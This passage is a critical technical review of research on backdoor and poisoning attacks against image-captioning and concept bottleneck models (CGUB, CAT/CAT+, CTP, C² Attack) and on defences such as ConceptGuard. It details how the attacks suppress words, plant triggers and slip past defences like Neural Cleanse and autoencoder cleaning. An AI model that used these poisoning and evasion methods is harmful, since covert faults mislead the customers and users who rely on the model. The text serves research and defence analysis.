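Attack success is the share of photographs for which the attacked model leaves out the word "cat" although the clean model used it. Shen and colleagues' counts imply a test set of 176 photographs. Whichever dataset the attacked model was trained on, the test photographs came from COCO, which is much larger than Flickr8k. The table compares CGUB with a clean model and with the most successful of five conventional backdoor attacks.

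| Training data | Image–caption pairs | "Cat" missing, clean | "Cat" missing, best conventional attack | "Cat" missing, CGUB | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, CGUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 30,000 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 34.1% | 104.8 | 96.6 |
| Flickr30k | 145,000 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| COCO | 566,747 | 0.0% | 27.3% | 98.9% | 137.9 | 118.5 |

The comparison with conventional attacks overstates CGUB's advantage. Those attacks normally rely on a mark in the image, but the researchers tested them on photographs without one. They also adapted the attacks by changing "dog" to "cat" in the training captions, and teaching a model to call dogs cats is unlikely to stop it from identifying cats correctly. The clean model is the better baseline, and CGUB clearly differs from it on all three datasets.

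Success rose with the size of the dataset. Shen and colleagues suggest that larger training sets make this kind of backdoor generalise better, but the comparison differed in more than size. Only the COCO model was tested on photographs from the collection it had trained on. COCO also contains many more cats than the other two datasets, which gave the model's concept layer more chances to learn which attributes go with the word "cat". Training on a small sample of COCO would help to separate these explanations.

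The COCO model also lost the most caption quality, with CIDEr falling by 14%. Most of that loss must come from captions of things other than cats, because the cat test had only 176 photographs and COCO's test set has 5,000 items.

### How much of the edit reaches the original head

During training, the attacker can read captions from either head to see how much of the edit transfers. Shen and colleagues did this on Flickr8k while varying the number of suppressed concepts. They also attacked the word "woman" and tested that attack on Flickr8k photographs. The table shows attack success.

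| Concepts suppressed | "Cat", concept head | "Cat", original head | "Woman", concept head | "Woman", original head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3% | 22.7% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 30.7% | 55.2% | 35.3% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 29.0% | 80.2% | 50.9% |
| 15 | 98.9% | 30.1% | 89.7% | 66.4% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 34.1% | 99.1% | 76.7% |

With five concepts suppressed, the concept head had almost stopped outputting "cat". Suppressing 15 more raised the original head's rate by only a few points. So for "cat", the limit was how well the change transferred from the concept head to the original head. For "woman", both heads kept changing as the researchers suppressed more concepts. This difference may arise because the "woman" photographs were more like the training data. Training makes the two heads agree on Flickr8k photographs, but that agreement may not hold for other kinds of photographs.

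Removing the agreement term lowered success in the original head from 34.1% to 12.5% for "cat" and from about 76% to 57.8% for "woman". The 57.8% is surprisingly high, since nothing was then pushing that head towards the edit. When only one concept was suppressed, the model omitted "woman" in just 2.6% of cases, so ordinary omissions can't explain the 57.8%. Much of the edit must have spread through the shared hidden state alone.

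Giving the agreement term more weight than in the main experiments didn't help much. At the highest weight, attack success was 35.2% for "cat" and 41.4% for "woman", and captions became worse for both. Increasing the weight of the caption term had a more consistent effect, improving captions but weakening the attack. At its highest weight, CIDEr rose to 103.8 for the "cat" model, close to the clean score, but attack success fell to 18.2% for "cat" and 28.4% for "woman".

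### Editing the running model instead

Shen and colleagues also tried a simpler method, test-time intervention. They left the connector unchanged and set the chosen concepts to zero while the model wrote its captions. This removed the word "cat" every time, but the captions also lost much of their sense. The table compares Flickr8k results for this method and for editing during training.

| Method | Concepts suppressed | Output read from | "Cat" missing | CIDEr |
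|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | Original head | 4.0% | 104.8 |
| Edit at test time | 5 | Concept head | 100% | 61.8 |
| Edit at test time | 20 | Concept head | 100% | 40.5 |
| Edit during training | 5 | Concept head | 97.1% | 95.9 |
| Edit during training | 20 | Concept head | 98.9% | 83.2 |
| Edit during training | 5 | Original head | 30.7% | 99.0 |
| Edit during training | 20 | Original head | 34.1% | 96.6 |

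With 20 concepts suppressed, the concept head edited during training had a CIDEr caption score of 83.2, compared with 40.5 for the one edited at test time. With five suppressed, the scores were 95.9 and 61.8. The delivered model scored 96.6 with 20 concepts suppressed, but it still wrote "cat" about two times in three. Comparing the two concept heads is fairer because both had almost stopped using the word.

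Training helps because the rest of the model can adjust. "Soft fur" contributes to the scores of many words besides "cat". Suddenly setting its activation to zero lowers all of those scores, and the frozen weights can't compensate. When the activation falls gradually during training, the caption term trains the connector to produce "dog", "rug" and the other words in other ways.

In this experiment, the concept head still scored 101.9 with one concept suppressed during training, nearly as well as the clean model. It computes every word from 100 visual attributes such as "soft fur", with no unnamed units to supply the grammar. The activations must therefore carry a lot of information beyond the attributes they are named for, which is leakage on a large scale. This is possible because the concept loss constrains only the average of each activation over the caption, so the values at individual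 positions can encode other things.

CGUB therefore suppresses the units that most raise the score for "cat", which may not be the units that represent whiskers and pointed ears. A natural control would be to suppress 20 concepts at random, as Basu and colleagues did with Steerling, but Shen and colleagues don't report one. Without it, the results show that editing these units works, but not that it works because the units represent the concepts they are named after.

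### What counts as a success

The success rate measures only whether a word is missing from the caption, so "a kitten on a sofa" counts as a success for the attacker even though the model has plainly recognised the animal. To see how often the model actually failed to recognise the animal, Shen and colleagues had a language model sort the successful captions into those that named something else, those that used a synonym, and those that left the animal out.

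| Training data | Successes, out of 176 | Named something else | Synonym | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 60 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Flickr30k | 124 | 107 | 0 | 17 |
| COCO | 174 | 126 | 26 | 22 |

Under a stricter standard that counts only outputs naming something else, the attack's success rate on COCO was 72% instead of 98.9%. That is still a large effect, and it differs from that of the conventional attacks, whose few successes were mostly synonyms or omissions. When the researchers trained BadNets, one of the conventional attacks, on COCO, 33 of its 49 successes were synonyms and only two named something else.

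The measure is even looser for adjectives. On Qwen2.5-VL, another model that describes images, success was 98.8% for "black", 94.5% for "white" and 89.2% for "red", compared with 55.1% for "cat" and 47.1% for "shirt". Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to colours being simple visual features. It may also be partly because a caption can leave out a dog's colour and still be accurate, whereas it is hard to describe a portrait of a cat without naming the animal.

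Results for other objects were mixed. On LLaVA trained with Flickr8k, success was 72.5% for "giraffe", 52.7% for "zebra" and 50.0% for "vase". The model sometimes called both giraffes and zebras dogs. Dogs are very common in Flickr8k, so this fits the idea that the model falls back on words the remaining captions protect. Vases sometimes became "a bouquet of flowers", which could be a fair description of the same photograph. On a third model, BLIP-2, CGUB removed "cat" in 69.7% of cases. Four conventional attacks did so in 47% to 49% of cases, so CGUB's advantage was much smaller than on LLaVA.

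### What does "unseen" mean?

The attack keeps the target label out of training only in the last stage, although its name and the paper's abstract both suggest that the model never trains on that label. Shen and colleagues first fine-tune a clean model on the full dataset, then train the concept layer, and they don't filter out the target word in either stage. This matters more in the second stage, because the attack uses the concept head's weights for "cat" to decide which concepts to suppress, and the concept layer could learn those weights from captions that mention cats.

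The model needs some exposure to cats, because a model that had never learned the word would have nothing to suppress. All three models had already learned it in their original training. The experiments cover only an attacker who has labelled pictures of cats, uses them to find the right concepts, and leaves them out of the final step. An attacker with no labelled pictures of cats might still succeed, because the agreement term also operates while the concept layer is learning and could teach it how the original head uses "cat". Nobody has reported a test of this.

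Even in the last stage, the filter removes captions, not pictures. COCO has nearly five captions for each photograph. If one is "a cat on a laptop" and another is "a messy desk with a computer", the rule as described removes the first but keeps the second, along with the picture. It would also keep a caption with the word "kitten", which may explain why synonyms appeared in the COCO results. When the target is "woman", many photographs of women could remain, because another caption of the same photograph might use "girl" or "person". A stricter experiment would remove every photograph that shows the target from all the stages the attacker controls.

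An attacker who is allowed to use examples of the target has a much simpler method. In a variant of the attack, Shen and colleagues kept the Flickr8k examples that contained the target word but replaced that word with arbitrary ones, so a caption might describe a dog as a "computer". The table shows the results for LLaVA.

| Target | Attack success | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
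| man | 98.0% | 107.3 | 104.5 |
| dog | 100.0% | 109.5 | 83.9 |
| beach | 100.0% | 103.5 | 90.8 |
| man and woman | 85.6% | 109.5 | 96.6 |

All four rates are higher than any CGUB reached on LLaVA with the same dataset. The comparison is inexact because the targets differ, and poisoning "dog" did a lot of damage to the captions. Still, it suggests that the concept layer is worth the added work only when false captions would expose the attacker, as when a customer audits the training data but lets the contractor write the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov similarly point out that someone who reads the code can find attacks that work through the loss, but few projects have tests that would detect them.

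### Damage to other words

An attack that removes one word by suppressing shared attributes will probably affect other words too. Shen and colleagues compared how often a clean model and the "cat" model failed to mention eight labels that were absent from the attack data.

| Label | Missing, clean | Missing, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 20% | 80% |
| teddy | 52% | 97% |
| candle | 47% | 54% |
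| knife | 46% | 50% |
| bus | 7% | 6% |
| balcony | 20% | 20% |
| mug | 25% | 25% |
| dragonfly | 0% | 0% |

The damage is concentrated in two labels, "teddy bear" and "mouse", and the researchers attribute it to a semantic link between those labels and cats. For teddy bears, the link may well be shared attributes such as soft fur. It is less clear for "mouse", because the word can also mean a computer mouse, which has no fur, and the paper doesn't separate the two meanings. The paper also gives no sample sizes, and round values such as 20% and 80% could come from a handful of photographs.

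Research on removing concepts for legitimate reasons offers a way to think about this damage. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ICED*, developed a method for making CLIP forget a chosen concept. They write an image's representation as a weighted sum of concepts, set the weights of the unwanted ones to zero, and train the image encoder towards the result. They prove that the removal changes the image's match with any other description by at most

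η · w,

where w is the total weight of the removed concepts and η is the largest overlap between that description and any one of them. If w is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.1, the match changes by at most 0.05. If the overlap is 0.8, it can change by as much as 0.4. The proof concerns CLIP's scores rather than captions, but the same reasoning suggests why a bus would survive an attack on cats better than a teddy bear.

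ICED also has one term to protect the other contents of each image and another to protect general knowledge. CGUB's caption term provides some of the same protection, but only for things that the remaining captions mention. It did not protect mice and teddy bears, because neither label appeared in the attack data. Shen and colleagues list reducing such side effects as a goal for future work, because they make the attack easier to notice.

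### A backdoor or targeted forgetting?

In BadNets, the network classifies stop signs correctly unless someone adds a sticker. In CGUB, any picture of a cat sets off the behaviour with nothing added, and the model is not meant to work normally on any cat picture.

Under some definitions of a backdoor, "contains a cat" can be a trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe a backdoored model as one that does its main task on most inputs and a different task on inputs with a certain feature. They call a backdoor "semantic" if the feature already occurs in unmodified inputs, such as a particular name in a film review. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) gives the example of two specific objects appearing together, and notes that semantic backdoors have been studied less than other kinds. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that only a small share of inputs should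 have the feature, since the model can't do both tasks well on the same inputs.

Other definitions fit CGUB less well. *Phantasia* (2026) defines a backdoor in this type of model as one that makes it produce text the attacker has specified when the trigger is present, whereas the CGUB attacker specifies only what the caption must not contain. The attack glossary from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats trojans and backdoors as more or less the same, and requires a trojan's trigger to be rare in normal use so that users don't become suspicious. Cats are common, so a customer who tried the COCO model on a few photographs of pets would see the fault within minutes.

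The same NIST report describes the Dropout Attack, which seems closer to CGUB. An attacker manipulates the randomness of training so that the model misses more members of certain classes. NIST lists the attack under supply-chain poisoning and doesn't require it to have a trigger.

CGUB's methods also resemble those of machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained model. In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to make a model forget a person's face or a type of object for reasons such as privacy. They first train the model on captions in which they have replaced the target, for example by calling a dog a rabbit. Shen and colleagues poison captions in much the same way in their simpler variant. The two projects differ in who asked for the change and whether the user knows about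 it.

CGUB deliberately produces an effect that unlearning researchers treat as a fault. Jia and colleagues explain that when training lowers the probability of one word, the probability of other words rises, and these may name objects that aren't in the picture. They prevent this by rewarding the model for using a broader term, such as "animal" instead of "dog". An attacker would rather have the model name the wrong object, because a confident wrong answer does more harm than a vague one.

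"Covert targeted forgetting" is probably the more accurate description of CGUB as tested, though even "forgetting" may be too strong. Jia and colleagues warn that a model can avoid a word while still recognising the thing it names, and they test for this with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person in a photograph is a certain football manager. Shen and colleagues measured CGUB only on captions. The frozen image encoder still extracts the same features from a cat as before, and the connector may pass on enough of them for the model to answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows a cat.

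The answer would also affect how long the attack lasts. According to *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that have stopped naming something may keep associations that a different question or further training can revive. If CGUB leaves such associations, a customer who later trained the connector on a few captioned photographs of cats might undo the attack without knowing about it. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues partly survived retraining, but the customer there had no examples of the trigger, whereas photographs of cats are easy to find.

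An attacker could avoid several of these weaknesses by choosing a rarer target. A model that stops mentioning one uncommon finding in x-rays would meet NIST's condition that the trigger be rare, and a test on a few hundred ordinary cases might never reveal the omission. But the concept layer would also have few examples of the target to learn from, and CGUB had its lowest success on Flickr8k, which has few cats.

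## Does a readable concept layer protect a model from backdoors?

The caption model that Shen and colleagues deliver no longer has a concept layer for a customer to inspect. A concept bottleneck model keeps its concept layer, so a person reading it might notice a backdoor. For example, if the model reports "bone spur" for a knee that plainly has none, a doctor has a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

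Baniecki and Biecek (2025) express this hope in *Birds look like cars*, after successfully attacking another kind of readable model, PIP-Net, which explains a prediction by highlighting patches of the image. They put a small mark in a corner of skin photographs and trained the network to reverse its diagnosis when the mark was present. In a simple version of this attack, the explanation may highlight the mark and so reveal the attack. They therefore added a loss term that kept the network's internal features for a marked photograph close to the original network's features for the same photograph without the mark. The most successful version of this attack changed the diagnosis for 91.0% of marked photographs, while accuracy on unmarked ones fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The highlighted patches often gave no sign of the mark.

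Baniecki and Biecek expected concept bottleneck models to be harder to attack in this way, because the labels fix what each unit should represent and a person can compare the named concepts with the image. They did not test this. They also wrote that there was no work on backdoors in concept bottleneck models, although Lai and colleagues had released a first version of their work on the subject in 2024.

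### Poisoning the concept labels

Lai and colleagues developed two backdoor attacks, CAT and CAT+. They assume the attacker controls a share of the training examples but not the training procedure, which is realistic when crowdworkers supply the concept labels. The attacker writes the trigger into the concept labels of the poisoned examples and changes those examples' class to the target class. The trigger covers 20 of 116 concepts in the bird dataset and 17 of 85 in AwA, a dataset of animal photographs. Both attacks use statistics of the training data to choose the concepts, and CAT+ adds them one at a time.

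To measure success, the researchers ran the encoder on test photographs from outside the target class, wrote the trigger into the concept layer, and counted how often the task head then predicted the target class. The table compares the two attacks with a trigger made of randomly chosen concepts. Without poisoning, the models classified 80.7% of birds and 84.7% of animals correctly.

| Data | Examples poisoned | Clean accuracy, CAT+ | Success, random concepts | Success, CAT | Success, CAT+ |
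|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 2% | 80.3% | 0.4% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
| Birds | 5% | 78.8% | 1.3% | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| Birds | 10% | 75.5% | 5.8% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| AwA | 2% | 82.9% | 1.6% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| AwA | 5% | 80.6% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| AwA | 10% | 77.0% | 9.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The choice of concepts matters. With random concepts, the attack almost always failed, although it damaged the model more, and clean accuracy on birds fell to 73.1% at 10% poisoning. Most of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from the false class labels, which all three methods share. Random choice is a weak baseline. Another rule for choosing concepts reached an attack success rate of 76.5% on birds, about 17 percentage points below CAT+.

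The bird results in the table are for one target species, which happened to suit CAT+. Lai and colleagues also tried 50 target species at 10% poisoning. CAT+'s success rate ranged from 0.03% to 95.1% and averaged 34%. It was above 50% for 18 species and below 10% for 13. CAT averaged 31%, and CAT+ beat it for only 26 of the 50 species. An attacker who needs the model to predict a particular species may well fail, unless any species will do and they can search for one that works.

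This variation also makes it hard to compare the two datasets. Lai and colleagues suggest that models trained on the bird data are more vulnerable because its concepts are more numerous and detailed, citing the 312 attributes in the original dataset, though their model used only 116. With a different target class, CAT+ reached 79.1% on AwA, so the gap between 93.0% and 65.3% may be due more to the chosen classes than to the concepts.

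### Can people spot the poisoned examples?

Lai and colleagues gave three computer vision experts 60 lists of bird concepts, half of them poisoned, and asked them to identify the poisoned ones. They also asked GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, the same question three times. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged lists that were poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned lists that were flagged). The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

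| Judge | Lists flagged, out of 60 | Poisoned lists caught, out of 30 | Correct judgements | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 59 | 30 | 51.7% | 0.67 |
| Expert 2 | 17 | 8 | 48.3% | 0.34 |
| Expert 3 | 3 | 1 | 48.3% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4V, three runs | 56 to 59 | 26 to 29 | 43.3% to 48.3% | 0.61 to 0.65 |

None of the experts did noticeably better than a coin toss, although their F1 scores were very different. Expert 1 scored 0.67 by flagging every list except one. Someone who flagged all 60 without reading them would also score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. GPT-4V flagged all 30 clean lists in each run.

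Afterwards, the experts blamed the number of concepts and the subtlety of the changes. One added that many labels seemed wrong anyway. That fits the data, because Lai and colleagues kept each photograph's own noisy labels instead of taking a majority vote for each species.

The test was harder than a real inspection. Baniecki and Biecek expected people to find a backdoor by comparing the concepts with the image, but the researchers told the experts not to rely on the photographs or the class labels. The result shows only that three people couldn't recognise a poisoned list of concepts by itself, not that people can't detect the attack.

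Counting the class labels would probably have revealed the poisoning, without any need to inspect the concepts. With 200 species, each accounts for about 0.5% of the data. Relabelling 10% of the examples as the target species raises its share to about 10.5%, or 21 times its normal share. Even at 2% poisoning, the target species would be five times as common as normal, and most of the photographs labelled as that species would show other birds.

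A majority vote would not remove the trigger, because at 10% poisoning the false examples of the target species outnumber the real ones by about 20 to 1. The vote would also copy the trigger into the real examples.

### How would the trigger get into the concept layer?

The success rates for CAT and CAT+ were measured by writing the trigger directly into the concept layer. An attacker normally can't do this, because a model in use computes its own concepts from a photograph. In the traffic-sign attack of Gu and colleagues, anyone could set off the backdoor by putting a sticker on a sign. CAT has no visible trigger like this, because the poisoned photographs look no different from the others.

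Lai and colleagues use joint training, so the task head never receives the altered concept labels directly. It can learn the trigger only if the encoder reproduces the false values for the poisoned photographs. Nothing visible marks those photographs, so the encoder presumably memorises them. If so, nothing in a new photograph would cause the encoder to produce the trigger.

The researchers therefore trained another network to make small changes to a photograph so that the poisoned model's encoder would output the trigger. They tested it on the full set of bird test images, using the CAT+ model whose attack success rate had been 93.0%. The rate fell to 53.3% when the attack started from altered images. The altered photographs had a structural similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Lai and colleagues call the changes largely imperceptible, but they also say the method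 needs to improve image similarity.

Altering the images requires more access than poisoning the data, because the network that alters them learns from the finished model's responses. An attacker with that access could more simply use adversarial images, which are altered to mislead an unpoisoned model. Baniecki and Biecek note that Sinha and colleagues had already studied such attacks on concept bottleneck models in 2023 and proposed a defence.

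A control on an unpoisoned model would separate the two explanations, but Lai and colleagues don't report one. They could train the same kind of image-altering network against a clean model, aiming for the same 20 concept values. If the altered images then led the clean model to predict the target class 45% of the time, the poisoning would account for only about 8 of the 53 percentage points. Such a result is possible because CAT+ builds its trigger from correlations between concepts and the target class, and some of the same values might also make a clean task head more likely to predict that class.

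Another control would alter images to get the target class directly, ignoring the concepts. If this misled the clean model more than 53% of the time, the backdoor might be real, but an attacker who can alter images this way would gain nothing from having it.

The 93.0% result also needs a control. Writing 20 values into the concept layer is a test-time intervention, and concept bottleneck models are designed so that such interventions change the answer. The comparison with random concepts shows that overwriting an arbitrary 20 is not enough, but the 20 chosen by CAT+ might change a clean model's answer too.

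A readable layer could still help at this stage, because an altered image works by making false concepts appear in the layer, where a person can compare them with the photograph. Up to 20 of the 116 entries would be wrong, which should be easier to notice with the bird in view. Lai and colleagues didn't test this. Leakage could weaken the check by hiding information in differences too small for a reader to notice. People may also not look at the concepts, just as some users in the experiment by Bogani and colleagues never edited one.

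The lack of a visible trigger may also explain why Neural Cleanse, an automatic check for backdoors, failed. For each class, it works out what change to an image would make the model predict that class, then flags classes for which the change is unusually small. When Lai and colleagues ran it on a model poisoned with CAT, it flagged two other species instead of the target. The training data had never linked the backdoor to a pattern in the image, so Neural Cleanse had little to find, though Lai and colleagues take the result as evidence that the attack is stealthy.

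### Splitting the concepts between classifiers

ConceptGuard, the defence proposed in *Guarding the Gate*, tries to limit the damage without finding the trigger. Several of its developers also worked on CAT. It divides the list of concepts into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and lets the classifiers vote:

1. A language-processing tool turns each concept's name into a vector, and a clustering algorithm puts concepts with similar vectors in the same group. Each concept belongs to exactly one group.
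2. Each group gets its own training set, which contains all the photographs and class labels but only that group's concepts.
3. A separate concept bottleneck model trains on each set.
4. Each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the class with the lowest number in the list wins.

If the trigger includes "olive eyes", only the classifier with eye colour among its concepts can learn to respond to it. The other classifiers should outvote that one.

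The developers tested bird models with 5% of the examples poisoned and a 20-concept trigger. With four groups, the success rate of CAT+ fell from 89.7% to 17.2%, and the rate for CAT fell from 44.7% to 11.6%. On AwA, with six groups, the success rate of CAT+ fell from 63.8% to 9.2%. As in the attack experiments, the developers measured these rates by writing the trigger into the concept layer.

The defence didn't reduce accuracy much, if at all. The poisoned bird model classified 78.7% of ordinary photographs correctly without the defence and 78.6% with it. The four classifiers averaged only 74.0% individually, so voting made up for the accuracy each lost by having fewer concepts. However, the defence requires training several models, and it probably makes them harder to correct. Each concept belongs to only one group, so a user who corrects "wing colour" changes at most one vote in four.

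### How large a trigger can the vote withstand?

ConceptGuard comes with a proof that a small enough trigger can't change the result. Suppose the classifiers trained on clean data give N_y votes to the winning class y and N_l votes to some rival l. A trigger of t concepts can reach at most t groups, because each concept belongs to only one. In the worst case, every classifier it reaches switches from y to the same rival. The winner then has N_y − t votes and the rival has N_l + t. The result stays the same for every rival if

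N_y − t ≥ N_l + t + b, or equivalently t ≤ (N_y − N_l − b)/2.

Here b is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certified trigger size is the largest t that satisfies this for all rivals.

With four groups, the best case is a unanimous vote for y, so N_y = 4 and N_l = 0. A trigger with one concept can change the vote to 3–1, and y still wins. A trigger with two concepts can make it 2–2. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so y is guaranteed to win only if it has the lowest number of all. The certified size is therefore 4/2 = 2 concepts for that class and 3/2 = 1.5, in practice one concept, for every other class. The trigger in the experiments had 20 concepts, which exceeds both limits.

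Even the certificate for two concepts is less useful than it looks. In the main experiments of Lai and colleagues, the attacker's target was the lowest-numbered class. Certifying photographs that the model already assigns to the target class gives no protection, because the attacker wants that answer. If the defender faces the same target, the guarantee for photographs assigned to any other class covers at most one concept.

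More groups would raise the limit, but only slowly. A defender would need 41 groups and a unanimous vote to certify every class against a trigger of 20 concepts. Each classifier would then have, on average, fewer than three of the 116 concepts, which is very little for telling 200 species apart.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which each trigger concept lands in a different group. If all 20 fell in one group, three of the four classifiers would be unaffected and win the vote. But 20 concepts scattered at random across four equal groups would reach all four more than 99% of the time.

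The fall from 89.7% to 17.2% must therefore have another cause, and the size of the trigger is a likely one. Splitting 20 concepts among four groups leaves about five in each. When Lai and colleagues attacked undefended bird models at 5% poisoning, the success of CAT+ depended heavily on how many concepts the trigger had:

| Concepts in trigger | Success of CAT+ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 28.4% |
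| 10 | 47.3% |
| 20 | 87.5% |

A classifier that receives five trigger concepts may often ignore them, and the attacker needs several classifiers to fail on the same photograph. This is a sensible reason to expect some protection, but not a guarantee. *Guarding the Gate* defines "certified accuracy" as the share of test examples that the model both classifies correctly and provably protects, but reports no values for it. With a 20-concept trigger and four groups, certified accuracy would be zero.

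### False labels reach every group

The proof also assumes that a classifier is unaffected if its group contains none of the trigger concepts. CAT breaks this assumption because it changes class labels as well as concepts, and every group's training set contains all the class labels. Suppose the trigger is the single concept "olive eyes" and the attacker relabels 5% of the photographs as crows. The classifier for wing concepts never receives the trigger, but it still trains on photographs of sparrows and terns labelled "crow", which may change some of its votes.

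*Guarding the Gate* compares the poisoned model with one trained on the data before the attack. The proof requires a group without trigger concepts to have the same training set in both cases. Relabelling changes that training set, so a trigger with one concept could change more than one vote, and the theorem as stated doesn't cover CAT or CAT+.

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier defence for text classifiers, avoids this mistake. It divides words, rather than concepts, into groups and proves a bound of the same form. For attacks that change labels, it compares the poisoned model with one trained on data that has the same false labels but no trigger words. A group without trigger words then has the same training set for both models. *TextGuard* also fixes the random seed, so that training twice on the same data gives the same classifier. Under these two conditions, each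 trigger word can affect only one classifier.

The same repair would work for ConceptGuard, because the groups depend on the names of the concepts, which the attacker doesn't change. But the repaired theorem guarantees only that adding a small trigger won't change the prediction of a model trained on the false labels, not that this prediction matches that of a model trained on clean data. At 5% poisoning, the target species has about 11 times its normal share of the labels, which could bias all four classifiers towards it before any trigger appears. The theorem would hold without repair for a clean-label attack, which doesn't change the class labels.

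The certificate does not cover altered images. The proof assumes that an attacker changes a few concept values and that each change reaches only one classifier. But all four classifiers receive the photograph, each through its own encoder, so an attacker who alters it could try to mislead all of them at once. *Guarding the Gate* reports no test with altered images, so there is no ConceptGuard figure to compare with the 53.3% that Lai and colleagues reached without a defence.

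### Do more groups give more protection?

If splitting the trigger weakens it, using more groups should weaken it further. ConceptGuard reports that attack success generally falls as the number of groups rises, but its results are uneven. The table shows the success of the CAT+ attack.

| Groups | Birds, 5% poisoned | Birds, 10% poisoned | AwA, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 92.4% | 63.8% |
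| 3 | 42.8% | 57.5% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 34.2% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 28.2% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 20.1% | 28.8% | 9.2% |
| 7 | 24.5% | 49.0% | 5.7% |
| 8 | 30.9% | 51.7% | 5.9% |
| 9 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

On AwA, the defence worked well with four or six groups, but with five it left the model slightly worse off than no defence. CAT showed a similar anomaly with four groups, succeeding 48.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% without the defence. On birds, the defence protected best against CAT+ with four to six groups and less well with seven or eight.

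The results probably vary because changing the number of groups also changes which concepts end up together. One division may confine most of the trigger to a minority of classifiers, while another spreads it across a majority. The developers don't report the spread between repeated runs, so some of the variation may also be chance. Either way, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, and so can't tell whether five groups is a good choice or the worst one.

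The size of the trigger also matters. When 10% of the bird examples were poisoned and the trigger used 23 concepts, CAT's success rate rose from 47.0% to 48.2% under the defence.

The developers also report large reductions in attack success for 13 target species, but the comparison is unreliable. They say the experiment used 5% poisoning, but the success rates they list for undefended models are identical to ones that Lai and colleagues obtained with 10% poisoning, and several are listed under the wrong species. For one species, they give the undefended success rate of CAT+ as 95.1%, while the attack paper gives 4.5%. The defended models' accuracy of about 80% matches the developers' other tests at 5% poisoning, so the defence probably faced a weaker attack than the undefended models did.

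ConceptGuard also needs a list of concepts to divide, so it doesn't apply to models without a concept layer, such as those attacked by Shen and colleagues and in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion*.

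## How could a backdoor made at the level of concepts be detected?

A common defence for models without a concept layer is to clean each image before the model receives it. This assumes that a trigger is something foreign, such as a sticker or a faint pattern, which a program can remove without harming the rest of the picture. When the trigger is an ordinary object such as a dog, the picture contains nothing foreign, and removing the dog would also ruin the caption.

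### Ordinary objects as triggers

Shen and colleagues designed a second attack, Concept-Thresholding Poisoning (CTP), with this weakness in mind. They first train a small classifier to score how strongly each of 100 common concepts appears in a photograph, using scores from CLIP as labels. They then choose one concept, such as "dog", and insert a fixed phrase into the captions of the roughly 1% of training photographs that score highest for it. They leave the photographs unchanged. After training on this mixture, the finished model, which does not include the classifier, writes ordinary captions for most pictures but adds the phrase when a dog is prominent.

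The table shows how often the phrase appeared for photographs above the threshold, and the CIDEr caption score for the other photographs.

| Training data | Success, LLaVA | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | Success, BLIP-2 | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 100.0% | 104.8 | 97.9 | 83.0% | 119.7 | 116.7 |
| Flickr30k | 95.8% | 92.9 | 83.8 | 100.0% | 96.6 | 92.3 |
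| COCO | 100.0% | 137.8 | 118.0 | 96.2% | 144.5 | 139.9 |

The attack also worked when the models answered questions about pictures, with success rates of 98.1% on LLaVA and 82.4% on BLIP-2. BLIP-2 models that learned the backdoor from COCO still showed it on 84% to 100% of trigger photographs from the two Flickr collections, so the backdoor was not specific to COCO. For less concrete concepts, success rates on Flickr8k ranged from 36% for "curved" to 100% for "yellow".

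Shen and colleagues tested one defence, a 2017 design based on an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress and rebuild clean images. An autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar content well and unfamiliar patterns badly, so passing a photograph through it can erase a trigger. The defence disabled the attacks that relied on marks in the image, but not CTP.

CTP is also easier to notice because a common trigger turns up in ordinary testing. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 30 of 1,000 test photographs pass the threshold. If the attack always worked, a customer who read 100 random captions would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing the inserted phrase at least once. The main experiments used the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection", which a reader would be unlikely to mistake for part of a caption.

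### The same idea in classifiers

*C² Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion*, describes an attack on image classifiers built on CLIP. The attacker finds the training images in which a chosen concept is strongest and changes only their labels. In the main results, the attack's success rate was 100% on CIFAR-10, 94% to 96% on CIFAR-100 and 90% to 94% on Tiny-ImageNet. These are collections of small photographs with 10, 100 and 200 classes, respectively. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

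The tests covered five defences. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and adds a border, which disturbs triggers near the edges. The autoencoder works as described above. SCALE-UP looks for images whose predicted label barely changes when their pixel values are rescaled. Fine-tuning retrains the model on clean images. ABL picks out suspicious training examples by their loss and trains the model to forget them. For the two harder datasets, the table compares the attack's success with that of BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger.

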